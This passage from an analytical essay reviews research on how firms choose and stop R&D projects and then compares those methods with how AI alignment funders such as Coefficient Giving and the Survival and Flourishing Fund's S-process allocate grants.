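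The best firms also did well on speed, which a selection method doesn't directly control. In *Best Practices for Managing R&D Portfolios* (Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt, 1998), the top performers reported faster projects as well as more valuable and better balanced ones. A scoring model could speed up projects if it led managers to run fewer of them, but no study had linked a method to having the right number of projects. A simpler explanation is that these firms were well run in general, and that good managers both finish projects on time and take care over how they choose them.

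*Winning at new products*, which draws on the American Productivity and Quality Center's research, suggests the same thing. It treats portfolio management and a clear innovation strategy as two of four factors behind strong performance in new products. If firms that use strategic buckets also have a good strategy, readers of a survey can easily attribute the strategy's benefits to the buckets.

Weak portfolios might also lead firms to use financial methods, rather than the other way around. A firm whose researchers have no exciting ideas will have a weak portfolio whatever method it uses, and may then turn to payback periods and NPV because little else distinguishes its projects. Pressure to cut costs could produce the same pattern, since it weakens the portfolio and gives the finance department more say.

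The 2007 review by Killen and colleagues describes another way portfolios can deteriorate. Small projects that build on what a firm already does produce results quickly and often, which steadily encourages managers to fund more of them. Long-term projects may offer no such encouragement for years. A firm's portfolio can then drift toward small projects even if nobody relies on financial ranking. Killen and colleagues also state that surveys of this kind can't establish causation.

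Researchers would need to compare equally careful firms to separate the effect of a method from the effect of how carefully a firm applies it. They could, for example, look only at firms that apply written rules to every project, then see whether those that rank by NPV do worse than those that use scores.

### More methods, or more consistent ones?

Cooper and Edgett conclude that the choice of tool "may not be that critical". They point out that the best performers use an average of 2.4 tools each, which readers might take to mean that combining methods improves a portfolio. In the 1999 paper, Benchmark businesses also tended to use multiple methods more than other firms did.

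But the average firm in the survey used about as many methods as the best firms did, 2.4, since the percentages of firms using each of the five methods add up to 238%. Either the best firms used only slightly more methods than average, or the researchers counted tools differently for the two figures. The Australian firms used two of the five methods on average, and their survey doesn't report whether those with more methods had better portfolios.

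Firms still have good reason to combine methods, since each covers something that others leave out. But the surveys don't show that a firm with two methods would benefit from adding a third or fourth.

The evidence for consistency is somewhat better. A method can improve only the decisions that managers use it for. If Acme's managers had exempted the two projects with executive sponsors, even an excellent ranking of the rest would have affected the assignment of only 34% of the firm's people. A cruder ranking of every project might have done more good.

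Even so, researchers disagree about whether a formal process helps. According to the 2007 review, the North American and Australian teams found that more formal processes went with better results, as did Jeffery and Leliveld, who studied IT projects in 2004. Dietrich (2006) and Loch (2000) challenged the claim. Loch, who later co-wrote the BMW study, had examined a single European technology manufacturer. One case can't overturn a survey of 205 firms, but it does show that the finding isn't universal. Most of the studies in the review concluded that a firm has to adapt its process to its own circumstances.

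### Who ran the surveys

The lead researchers had a commercial interest in how firms manage projects. Cooper developed Stage-Gate, a trademarked version of the gate process, and the biographical notes to the 1997 paper by Cooper and colleagues mention client companies that had adopted it. Edgett worked as a consultant and directed a product development institute. In their handbook chapter, Cooper and Edgett tell firms without a gate process to install one before doing anything else.

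Their funding raises fewer concerns. Esso Chemical Canada and a research center at McMaster University, where the researchers worked, funded the North American survey. Neither funder had an obvious reason to prefer one selection method to another.

Cooper and Edgett's interest is more likely to affect their advice to adopt a formal process than their criticism of financial ranking. It could affect both, though, because a company's accountants can calculate NPV without help, while the company may well hire a consultant to design a scorecard or run a strategy exercise. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, and Killen and Hunt, who did not take part in the original survey, got similar results in Australia. But Kleinschmidt was involved in both studies, so researchers with no connection to the first still need to test the findings.

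### What counts as a financial method

Firms in the financial group could be relying on any of several measures, from payback period to expected commercial value (ECV), and different measures can lead them to choose very different projects.

The payback period is the time a project takes to earn back its cost. Suppose two projects each cost $10 million. One earns $5 million a year for three years, and the other earns $2.5 million a year for 12 years. The first pays back in two years and the second in four, so a firm that ranks by payback will choose the first. But at a 10% discount rate, the first has an NPV of about $2.4 million and the second about $7 million. If many of the financial firms relied on payback, that alone could explain why their portfolios were unbalanced and contained less valuable projects.

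Firms that use NPV can rank projects well or badly. Clay Products got a more valuable portfolio by ranking on NPV per dollar than it would have by ranking on NPV alone, yet both rankings would count as financial methods. The published comparisons don't separate the two, so they can't show whether firms that used financial methods would have done better by abandoning financial ranking or by improving it.

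Neither survey had a separate category for constrained or mean-variance optimization, and probably very few of the surveyed firms used either, since both are rare. Even if five of the 205 North American firms had optimized their portfolios and called the method financial, they would have been only 6% of the financial group, too few to change its average much. The low ratings are therefore evidence about financial ranking, not about optimization.

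## How projects are approved and stopped in practice

Surveys record which method managers say weighs most in their decisions, but not what happens when they meet to decide. A firm can calculate an NPV for every project and still approve whatever its executives already wanted. Internal audits, observed meetings and experiments show more about how managers get from the calculation to the decision.

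### Reviews that stop nothing

The large consumer firm that audited 60 of its projects found that 88% had gone through reviews with no real chance of being stopped. A manager at another firm told Cooper and colleagues that for every ten projects that enter the process, all ten go into development and reach the market, and one succeeds. Some managers also complained that stopped projects came back, perhaps under a new name.

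An invented example shows what weak gates can cost. Suppose each of ten projects costs $1 million before the gate that leads to development and $4 million after it. If all ten continue and one succeeds, the firm pays $50 million for that success. Stopping five at the gate would cut spending to $30 million, but managers who chose the five at random would have a 50% chance of stopping the future success, which would raise the expected cost per success to $60 million. If managers could reduce that chance to below 40%, the firm would pay less per success than if it continued all ten. With these costs, a gate is worth having even if managers are only slightly better than chance at spotting failures.

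Projects that nobody stops also tie up staff. In both large surveys, firms rated themselves lowest on having the right number of projects. Cooper and colleagues found that overloaded teams skimped on early work, such as learning what customers wanted, and finished late. Managers under pressure then favored small projects they could complete quickly and cheaply. Eskerod, Blichfeldt and Toft also report from case studies that companies have particular trouble finishing or stopping projects (*Questioning the rational assumption underlying decision-making within project portfolio management literature*, 2004).

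### Inside one company's portfolio meetings

Few researchers have watched managers make these decisions. Varnes (2005), in *Managing Product Innovation through Rules*, studied an international plastics manufacturer that used gates and held a quarterly portfolio meeting. A general manager chaired it, and the vice presidents of the business units attended. In September 2003 the portfolio contained 62 projects with a total expected value of about €250 million, and the managers discussed 33 of them.

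The company had detailed written rules, but Varnes counted departures from the rules for gates in 62% of cases.

| Rule on paper | What happened in September 2003 |
|---|---|
| Managers discuss every project that is ready for its next stage | They skipped three, mainly because the business unit responsible had no seriously delayed projects to discuss |
| Managers decide at the meeting which projects to stop | Vice presidents had already ended at least three |
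| Projects in the portfolio have an expected NPV of at least €2 million | Thirteen had less |
| Managers set priorities to maximize cash flow over time | They did not rank the projects |

Before the meeting, one vice president had already ended a year-late project and was acquiring a patent to use instead. At the meeting, the vice president justified the decision by pointing out that the project's expected NPV was below the €2 million minimum. When a new project with an expected NPV of €1.1 million came up, the vice president responsible for it said, "We can easily increase it". The managers approved the project as strategically important, and its expected NPV was still €1.1 million in the next report.

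Stopping a project was rarely final. One vice president had halted a project expected to be worth €5.3 million because the technology didn't work, but the meeting report recommended rewriting the project and resubmitting it. The chairman surprised the others by stopping another project during the meeting, but the managers then passed it to a different business unit to be reworked.

Some rules conflicted. A vice president said that one project had met every criterion, and someone replied that the company couldn't really make the product. Three test runs would have better shown whether it could, but they would have delayed the launch by six to nine months, and the company marked late projects in red. The chairman approved the project, reasoning that the product was difficult but not impossible to make.

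A project's expected value could also change after a decision. The managers agreed that another project could go ahead once it had passed a missing manufacturing check, although the project would slow production by 10%. The vice president had argued that it would save costs elsewhere. By November, its expected NPV had risen from €1.9 million to €2.82 million. Varnes sees this as managers collecting information to support a choice they had already made. The increase may also have been a fair correction, if the savings were real and the first estimate had left them out.

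The company's structure helps explain why nobody ranked the projects. Each business unit controlled its own money, so ranking all the projects together would have moved money from one vice president to another. One vice president asked to speed up two projects with a combined expected NPV of €25.3 million. The chairman replied that the vice president should arrange it outside the meeting, or the meeting would take all day. Varnes found no sign that the projects' end dates later changed.

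Between September and November, the total value of active projects rose from €221 million to €267 million, but no unit's share of the total changed by more than about two percentage points. Varnes suspects that an unwritten rule protected these shares. But three months is a short time, and the shares would probably have changed little anyway because managers stopped so few projects.

*From Models to Practice* (Christiansen and Varnes, 2008) suggests that managers often ask what someone in their position ought to do in the situation, rather than which option would have the best consequences. At this company, a good vice president kept projects on schedule and didn't attack a colleague's projects. The rules still had some influence, because they gave people a common language and made them think about profit, which the general manager said was the real purpose of the calculations.

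This evidence comes from one company, and most of the detail comes from a single meeting, but practitioners recognize some of the behavior elsewhere. *Making the hard decisions*, published by APM, a professional body for project managers, describes meetings where everyone has agreed on the decision beforehand and regular meetings where members approve decisions without discussion.

### Where the managers spent their time

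Bentzen, Christiansen and Varnes (2011), in *What Attracts Decision Makers' Attention?*, timed the discussion of each project at the September and November meetings and tested which project features explained the differences in length.

| Feature of the project | Share of variation explained, September | Share of variation explained, November |
|---|---|---|
| New to the portfolio | 72.6% | 98.3% |
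| Business unit that owned it | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| Stage of development | 9.2% | 0.3% |
| Completeness of its records | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| Expected NPV | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Delayed projects did not get significantly more discussion time than others. This can be consistent with Varnes's finding that the color system directed attention to late projects, since a red mark may have put a project on the agenda without making the discussion longer.

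In September, the managers spent an hour and a half on new projects, or about 13 minutes for each of the seven they approved. They spent only an hour on the dozens of projects already under way, which left little time to question whether any of them should stop. It makes sense to spend longer on a new project, because someone has to explain it and rejecting it early is cheaper than stopping it later.

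The company gave each project's records up to 46 points, mostly for filling in fields in a database, so a project with a wildly wrong sales forecast could get full marks. The managers may therefore have ignored how complete the paperwork was without ignoring good evidence.

### Evidence, power and opinion

Kester, Griffin and colleagues (2009), in *An Integrated Model of Portfolio Decision-Making Processes*, took a broader approach. They studied two food companies, a maker of medical devices and a financial services firm, conducting 75 interviews and observing 13 meetings. They published the full study in 2011. It distinguishes three ways of reaching a decision:

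- With evidence, managers debate the assumptions behind technical, financial and market information.
- With power, the aims of a person or group win out over other people's aims, or even the company's.
- With opinion, managers rely on their overall impression and past experience.

Most decisions are based on some mixture of evidence, power and opinion. Firms used more evidence when departments worked closely together, when managers questioned what the numbers meant, and when people outside marketing also met customers. Office politics encouraged decisions based on power, and reliance on intuition encouraged decisions based on opinion.

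Kester and colleagues don't think firms should base decisions on evidence alone. Collecting it takes time, and forecasts remain incomplete and partly wrong. An expert's opinion can be sound, and a powerful executive acting in the company's interest can move money quickly when a competitor changes direction. Their view is reasonable, but they did not count how many decisions of each kind turned out well, so the study can't show which mixture of evidence, opinion and power is best.

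A later survey tested a different part of their theory. Kester, Hultink and Griffin, in *An Empirical Investigation of the Antecedents and Outcomes of NPD Portfolio Success* (2014), questioned two managers in each of 189 Dutch firms. They measured whether managers had an overview of all projects, had clear priorities, and could make and change decisions quickly. Firms with a good overview and quick decisions reported better strategic fit, more valuable projects and better balance. Firms with more valuable portfolios tended to have higher customer satisfaction, sales growth and profit relative to competitors. Strategic fit was linked directly only to customer satisfaction.

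Asking two people makes the survey depend less on one manager's mood than the North American and Australian surveys did. But the senior manager alone rated market performance and also contributed to the portfolio ratings, so that manager's mood could still explain some of the link between the two. The researchers' first statistical model fitted the data poorly. They removed three links from the model and got a good fit, but they tested the revised model on the same firms. They also did not ask how far decisions relied on evidence, power or opinion, so the survey doesn't show that firms do better when they use more evidence.

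### Why managers persist with failing projects

Failing projects survive partly because of politics, but experiments show that individual managers also hold on to them, a tendency psychologists call escalation of commitment. Schmidt proposed in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* that people continue with failing projects for reasons unrelated to the forecasts. When Schmidt and Calantone (2002) tested this idea in an experiment, managers who had started a project were less likely to see that it was failing, and more likely to keep funding it, than managers who took it over later.

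*Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?* also suggested that managers would be especially reluctant to end innovative projects because they found them exciting. In its experiments, participants were more willing to continue with an innovative product than with a routine one, even when the forecasts were equally poor.

Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, compared three explanations for why managers persist with failing new products. A manager who made the original decision may simply stick to it. Having made that decision may also distort how the manager reads new information. Or the manager's early optimism may distort that reading, whoever made the decision. In their experiments, managers could persist without having made the original decision, and early optimism was the main cause.

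To see how such distortion works, suppose a manager initially gives a new product an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that poor test sales are three times as likely for a product that will fail as for one that will succeed. The odds should fall to 4 to 3 (a 57% chance of success) after one poor test and to 4 to 9 (31%) after a second. If the manager treats each poor result as only one and a half times as likely for a failing product, the chance of success will still seem to be 64% after two tests. Continuing after the first poor result could be sensible, but the manager would be learning too little from the results.

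Better data may not solve this problem. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, researchers gave senior executives a failing product launch and tested five ways to reduce their bias toward continuing. Giving executives better information or asking them to set their own stopping rule at launch helped little. Bringing in a new decision-maker or committing executives to a stopping rule that someone else had set worked better.

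These results partly conflict. Schmidt and Calantone found that people persisted more with projects they had started, while Biyalogorsky and colleagues found that people could persist with projects they hadn't started. Both can be true if starting a project is one of several sources of optimism. In that case, bringing in a new manager may help only if the old one doesn't pass on the same optimistic forecast. The experiments also simplify the decision. Ending a real project can put people out of work, which gives managers another reason to continue, and a real manager may know something that the forecasts leave out.

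### How panels treat novel projects

Novel projects have trouble getting funded, though managers may be reluctant to stop them once they have started. In *Evaluating novelty*, Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues (2017) studied how a professional services firm with offices in 33 countries chose R&D projects. Eight panels of senior managers and leading engineers decided how much of each request to fund.

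The share of requested money that panels granted rose with a project's novelty up to a point, then fell. ESMT Berlin, the business school where one of the researchers works, reports that very novel projects received little or no funding.

Panels with heavy workloads were less favorable to novel proposals, and panels with more varied expertise were more favorable. Sharing an office with the applicant made panel members harder on novel proposals. ESMT Berlin's *The biases that keep good R&D projects from getting funded* suggests two reasons. Panel members may scrutinize a colleague's proposal more closely to avoid accusations of favoritism, and they may fear for their own reputation if a risky project from their office fails.

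Even the order of proposals made a difference. Bocconi University's *Why firms smash innovative research and development projects* describes an analysis of 763 decisions by one of the panels. A project was less likely to get money if the panel had funded the one before it. The firm had randomized the order, so differences in quality are an unlikely explanation. A scorecard with fixed descriptions for each rating might reduce this effect, since panel members would compare each project with the same standard instead of with the last proposal.

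The findings on novelty are harder to judge. Very novel projects may fail more often, in which case smaller grants could be sensible. Showing that the panels made a mistake would require knowing what the rejected projects would have achieved. A firm could learn this by funding a few proposals its panel had rejected and tracking the results. Criscuolo recommends adding outside experts with no connection to the applicants, and notes that the drug company GlaxoSmithKline has used outsiders to assess plans from competing R&D units.

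If the results on persistence and on panels both hold more widely, a firm could start too few bold projects and stop bad ones too late. Adding money for novel projects would address only the first problem. The firm would also need someone other than a project's supporters to decide when to stop it.

### A process that changed decisions at SmithKline Beecham

SmithKline Beecham, a drug company that later became part of GlaxoSmithKline, faced the same politics in the early 1990s. It depended on project leaders for information, but they were competing with each other for money. *How SmithKline Beecham Makes Better Resource-Allocation Decisions* (Sharpe and Keelin, 1998) describes the company's solution. Sharpe was a manager there, and Keelin worked for a decision-analysis consultancy.

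Previously, each team had presented one plan as the only reasonable way forward, which left senior managers to accept it or reject it. The new process required at least four options:

- continue with the current plan
- do more with a larger budget
- do less with a smaller budget
- end the project while saving as much of its value as possible

Colleagues from outside the team reviewed the options before anyone had calculated their value, so they could suggest better ones before the team had numbers to defend. The company then valued every option in the same way, using decision trees and a common set of information. Reviewers could see where each estimate came from and compare it with estimates for other projects. Senior managers discussed how to divide the money only after this valuation was complete.

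An invented example shows why the extra options matter. A company has $15 million to spend on two projects. Under the current plans, Project X costs $10 million and is worth $20 million, and Project Y costs $5 million and is worth $15 million. The company can afford both, for a total value of $35 million. But X would still be worth $17 million if its budget were cut to $5 million, and Y would be worth $24 million if its budget were raised to $10 million. Making both changes would raise the total value to $41 million for the same $15 million. A company that ranked only the two current plans would miss this option, even if its figures were accurate.

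Sharpe and Keelin report that the new portfolio was worth 30% more than the old one for the same money. The return on each additional dollar invested had tripled, from $5 to $15. The company then increased its development spending by more than 50%. Because managers chose among several versions of each project under a shared budget, the process was closer to constrained optimization than to ranking projects in a list.

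The increase in spending is good evidence that the process changed decisions, but weaker evidence that it improved them, because the 30% gain compares forecasts rather than drug sales. Choosing the options with the highest estimates also tends to favor overestimated ones. Sharpe and Keelin both had reason to present the process favorably. Because the company changed several things at once, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the valuations and how much from asking teams for more options.

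The comparison with the plastics manufacturer is still useful because both companies calculated expected values. The plastics manufacturer's vice presidents supplied figures for their own projects and rarely challenged each other's, whereas at SmithKline Beecham people outside the team examined the options and estimates before the company divided the money. SmithKline Beecham's senior managers therefore had more reason to trust the figures.

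### What a formal method does besides calculating

A calculation can help managers see which of their disagreements affect a decision. The new product in the earlier ECV example is worth $19 million if the technology works and needs another $4 million of development. Two managers may argue over whether its chance of technical success is 50% or 30%. The ECV is $5.5 million in the first case and $1.7 million in the second, so if money isn't scarce, both managers should want to continue. Stopping would make sense only if the chance were below 21%. The managers can then move on to a question that might change the decision, such as how much the product will sell.

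A formal method can also make it easier to stop a project without blaming anyone. If a firm decides in advance that a project will end when its ECV falls below zero, the project's leader needn't admit poor judgment. The experiments on failing launches suggest that someone other than the leader should set this rule. Someone else should probably check the estimates too, since the leader may inflate the forecast to avoid triggering the rule. *Cues* (Killen, 2016), a paper on how power affects portfolio decisions, gives examples of people slanting estimates to keep projects going.

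The same features can disguise a choice that managers have already made, as the €2 million minimum did. An outsider who sees only the final figures can't tell whether the calculation influenced the decision. A firm could find out by asking each project's sponsor to write down the preferred decision before anyone does the calculation, and by keeping every later version of the estimates. After a year or two, it could count how often the calculation had led managers to overrule a sponsor, and how often an estimate had risen just after someone questioned the project. If managers almost never overrule a sponsor, the method probably has little effect on which projects get money.

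## How funders of AI alignment research choose grants

Some AI alignment researchers develop methods for training AI systems to act as people intend. Others study a model's internal workings or test whether it behaves differently when people aren't monitoring it. Funders rarely report alignment spending separately. Their totals usually cover AI safety more broadly, including computer security, training for new researchers and sometimes policy.

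Like SmithKline Beecham's senior managers, these funders depend on information from people competing for their money. Most have staff or advisers judge each proposal. The main exception is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which uses an algorithm to turn its advisers' estimates into grants.

### The main funders in late 2026

The figures below for the largest funder come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Most of the other figures come from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that often relies on best guesses.

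| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Closest corporate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | 351 | Over 1,000 | Gates, with staff judging each grant against a minimum standard |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors | Over 60 | About 350 | Staff judgment |
| OpenAI Foundation, new to AI safety grants in 2026 | 0 | About 250 | Unclear |
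| SFF (all causes) | 34 | 20 to 40 | Constrained optimization, with some reserved shares |
| Lightcone Commons, new in 2026 | 0 | 15 to 25 in its first round | Constrained optimization, without reserved shares |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About 3 | 3.7 left to spend before it closes | Managers' judgment |

The Longview figure is especially rough because the digest doubled a half-year estimate. Some money also appears twice, since the Long-Term Future Fund is giving part of its balance through Lightcone Commons.

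The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, runs the Alignment Project, a fund solely for alignment research. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from the government, companies and charities, and had about £27 million by February 2026. It invites proposals on a published list of topics. Coefficient used a similar open call in 2025, offering about $40 million across 21 research areas, according to Longterm Wiki. Such a list works like a set of strategic buckets only if the funder reserves money for each topic. Otherwise, it influences what researchers propose but not how the funder divides its budget.

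### Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund

Coefficient gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025.

At Coefficient, one grantmaker investigates a proposal, compares it with a minimum standard (the funding bar), and typically needs approval from only one other person. Coefficient expects to reject many good proposals so that it can prioritize the most important ones. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization.

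This resembles a firm where gates dominate, because staff judge projects one at a time. With a single approver, fewer people can block an unusual project, but an inflated plan is also more likely to get through. But a larger group isn't always better at spotting inflated plans, as the plastics manufacturer's meetings showed.

Like SmithKline Beecham, Coefficient encourages some teams to propose larger budgets, though SmithKline Beecham required cheaper plans too.

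Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, which may help explain the move to larger grants. Suppose a grantmaker has 100 hours of staff time. Ten grants of $100,000 would take ten hours each and produce benefits worth three times their cost, a net gain of $2 million. Two grants of $10 million would take 50 hours each and produce benefits worth one and a half times their cost, a net gain of $10 million. The large grants do less good per dollar but more per hour, so a funder with plenty of money and too few staff should prefer them.

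Coefficient's staff also look for people to start projects that nobody has proposed. This takes more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) explains that the staff closed an open call to free up time for it. Looking for new projects addresses the weakness that Si, Kavadias and Loch saw in firms that concentrate on choosing from a list of candidates.

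The Long-Term Future Fund specialized in small grants to individuals and new projects. It has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Resolution's grant alone is more than four times that amount.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) relied mostly on part-time managers who otherwise did the kind of work it funded. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its 2026 closing announcement, argues that full-time grantmakers have little contact with technical work and struggle to develop deep views of their own. When the managers decided to step back, they closed the fund rather than pass on its name because they thought its track record mostly reflected particular people's judgment. About a quarter of the remaining money will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time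 team.

### How the S-process works

SFF organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its method is called the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with 12 advisers, called recommenders. The main steps are:

1. An applicant gets a speculation grant, a fast payment that a trusted individual can approve before the main round. Applications without one are rarely considered.
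2. Recommenders skim the applications and investigate some of them closely. For each of these, they draw a curve showing how the value of another dollar falls as the grant grows.
3. They discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how the value of giving each one more money to direct falls.
5. Software allocates the money in small steps. At each step, it picks the recommender Tallinn values most at that point, then the project that this recommender values most.
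6. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

The simplest curve is a straight line, which needs only two numbers. If a is the value of the first $1,000 and b is the amount at which more money stops helping, the next $1,000 after a grant of x is worth:

m(x) = a × (1 − x/b)

Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to direct and is considering two projects, Alpha and Beta. Alpha's first $1,000 is worth 10 points, and Alpha can use up to $400,000. Beta's first $1,000 is worth 6 points, and Beta can use up to $600,000. The software funds only Alpha until Alpha has $160,000, when another $1,000 for Alpha is also worth 6 points. It then funds both until the money runs out, with $200,000 for Alpha and $100,000 for Beta. At that point, another $1,000 for either would be worth 5 points.

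For a single recommender, this is constrained optimization with partial funding. Because each dollar a recipient gets is worth less than the one before, always giving the next dollar where it is worth most produces the highest total the budget allows. Here the total is 2,050 points, compared with 1,875 if Alpha received everything.

The result can change a great deal if an applicant asks for more or another recommender joins.

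| Situation | Alpha's grant | Beta's grant |
|---|---|---|
| One recommender with $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| The same recommender believes Alpha could use up to $800,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| A second recommender has $350,000 and wants to fund only Beta | $300,000 | $350,000 |

In the middle row, Alpha's first dollar is worth no more than before, but the value of each additional dollar falls more slowly, so Alpha gets all the money. Applicants therefore have a reason to describe ambitious plans for a large budget, and recommenders need to judge whether those plans are realistic.

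The last row assumes that both recommenders spend at a steady pace and finish at the same time. The first recommender still likes Beta, but leaves it for the second to fund and gives all their own money to Alpha. With several recommenders, each directs a share of the money, and the algorithm doesn't maximize a total they have agreed on. A project can therefore get funded with one enthusiastic supporter, and nobody can veto it.

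In a possible example from the 2025 results, recommenders recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit. One group of three recommenders directed all but $46,000 of this, and the six in the main group directed the rest. The main group may have thought less of the institute or seen less need to fund it once others had.

SFF also used a simulated recommender whose curves were the average of everyone's, which helps projects that many people like moderately. FAR AI, another research nonprofit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 through this simulated recommender.

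The S-process has no term for overlap, so if Alpha and Beta are studying the same problem, recommenders have to account for that when they draw their curves. It also doesn't use correlations between outcomes, so it isn't mean-variance optimization.

### Reserved shares that moved

SFF divided its 2025 recommenders into a main track and two smaller ones. The Freedom Track dealt with AI concentrating power, and the Fairness Track with AI helping disadvantaged people. Each track had an expected budget, much like a strategic bucket, but the final amounts differed greatly from those budgets.

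| Source of recommendation | Expected ($ million) | Recommended ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6–12 | 14.97 |
| Freedom Track | 2–4 | 13.99 |
| Fairness Track | 2–4 | 1.80 |
| Simulated average recommender | Not stated | 3.58 |
| **Whole round** | **10–20** | **34.33** |

Recommenders often supported applications outside their own track, so the tracks determined who gave advice more than what kind of work got funded. Most of the money still went to AI, about $29 million according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

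The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) kept the three tracks for 2026, expecting to give $10 million to $20 million through the main track and $2 million to $4 million through each of the others. It added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each also with $2 million to $4 million. These rounds are closer to true buckets, because each round's recommenders consider only applications to that round.

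Unlike a list of approved grants, the curves also show which projects recommenders would fund next if they had more than the original budget. SFF could therefore publish *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) for other donors.

### What participants and critics report

A recommender in the 2026 round criticized the process in *SFF is very suboptimal*. SFF had told recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. Recommenders had to form an opinion on at least 50 of roughly 200 applications. Thirty hours would allow 36 minutes for each of those 50, even with no meetings and no time spent on the other 150.

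Some curves also didn't match what recommenders believed. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The recommender raised this limit for some applicants after the critic objected. A participant, who may have been the same recommender, replied that the limit made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the criticism.

The critic expected more errors with matching pledges, which SFF pays only if an applicant raises money elsewhere. Recommenders learned the details late, and several may have left the settings at their defaults. The process also took five months from deadline to decision.

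The organization that runs the rounds replied that applications had risen from about 120 to 200 in a year but the required workload was otherwise unchanged. It also said speculation grants had already provided over $8 million in April and May.

Despite these faults, the critic guessed that SFF's grants achieve over half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four rounds, agreed with the specific criticisms in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) but viewed the process positively. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* praises the S-process as an efficient way to use talented people's judgment. These are opinions, since none of the writers measured what the projects achieved.

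Some limits would remain even if the software worked perfectly. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, by the same critic, points out that a permanent foundation can attach conditions to a grant, act privately and make someone responsible for following each grantee. Temporary recommenders also find it hard to recruit people for a needed project that doesn't exist yet, because they can't promise the money.

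Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-process, replied that a foundation's staff share a reputation and so tend to present a united front to their funder. Recommenders with different views criticize each other where the funder can see it.

Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) introduces a platform that opens the S-process to more funders and drops some of SFF's requirements. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise and don't have to attend meetings. The first round was due to produce recommendations by October 23, 2026, with further rounds about every three months.

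When two funders support the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would give it up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in that proportion and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct. This fee pays for careful work, but it also gives them a reason to recommend projects that funders already like.

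BMW's engineers abandoned optimization partly because they couldn't follow the calculation. Some SFF recommenders seem to have had similar trouble, yet funders have distributed more than $100 million with the S-process. They have probably kept using it partly because dedicated staff maintain the software and run the rounds, whereas BMW's group depended on visiting researchers. The S-process can also fund part of a request, which probably makes its results more stable.

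### The case for relying on judgment

Many of these funders practice hits-based giving, accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Open Philanthropy argued for this approach in 2016, comparing itself to venture capital investors. It said that a funder who insists on strong evidence or expert agreement will miss some of the best opportunities, because unusual ideas rarely have either.

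This is consistent with expected value, which can favor a project with a small chance of success, as it favored the new technology in the earlier ECV example. The disagreement is over whether anyone can estimate such a small chance well enough for a formula to help.

Hits-based giving also makes a funder's judgment hard to check. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants of $1 million, and each has an independent 5% chance of producing $40 million in benefits. The grants are worth $40 million on average, twice their cost, but there is a 36% chance that none succeeds. If the chance of success is instead 2%, the grants are worth less than they cost on average, but there is still a 33% chance that at least one succeeds. A single success or a run of failures is therefore weak evidence of whether the funder chooses well.

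Funders also differ about which future to prepare for. A funder that practices worldview diversification divides its money among several sets of beliefs and values instead of giving it all to the one that seems most convincing. Coefficient organizes most of its AI teams by theme, to allow for uncertainty about when very powerful AI might arrive, and has a separate team planning for its arrival within a few years. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, plans to keep part of one fund's balance out of nuclear weapons policy, partly because its donors have different worldviews (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026).

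Both policies resemble strategic buckets. The S-process can achieve something similar without fixed shares, because Tallinn can divide the money among recommenders who disagree.

### Have past grants worked?

Published evaluations of alignment grants are scarce. Giving What We Can evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it for recommendations, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds*. That decision is an outside endorsement of the fund, but it doesn't measure what the grants achieved.

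Manifund, a platform that lets selected people make grants independently, describes one of its own successes in *Regranting in 2026* (2026). In 2023, four of its grantmakers gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates that if the grant had been an investment in a company, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its program had spent in total.

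The calculation shows that Manifund's grantmakers backed a group that a much larger funder later wanted to support. But it values Timaeus by the money Resolution raised, not by its research. If Coefficient overestimated Resolution, Manifund's figure is too high. Manifund also picked the example after seeing how it turned out, and Timaeus might have found its first funding elsewhere.

No alignment funder appears to have published a comparison of its grantees with the applicants it rejected. There also appears to be no published use of mean-variance optimization for alignment research. The S-process is the only clear case of constrained optimization, and nobody seems to have tested whether its grants achieve more than grants made by a simple ranking or an equal split would have.

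SFF is well placed to run such a test, because its software records every change that recommenders make to an application's evaluation. Independent researchers could rate the work of funded and rejected applicants from an early round without knowing who had been funded. SFF could then see whether the projects that recommenders valued most had produced better research, and whether discussion had made their evaluations more accurate.

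## Does the corporate record count against formal models for alignment grants?

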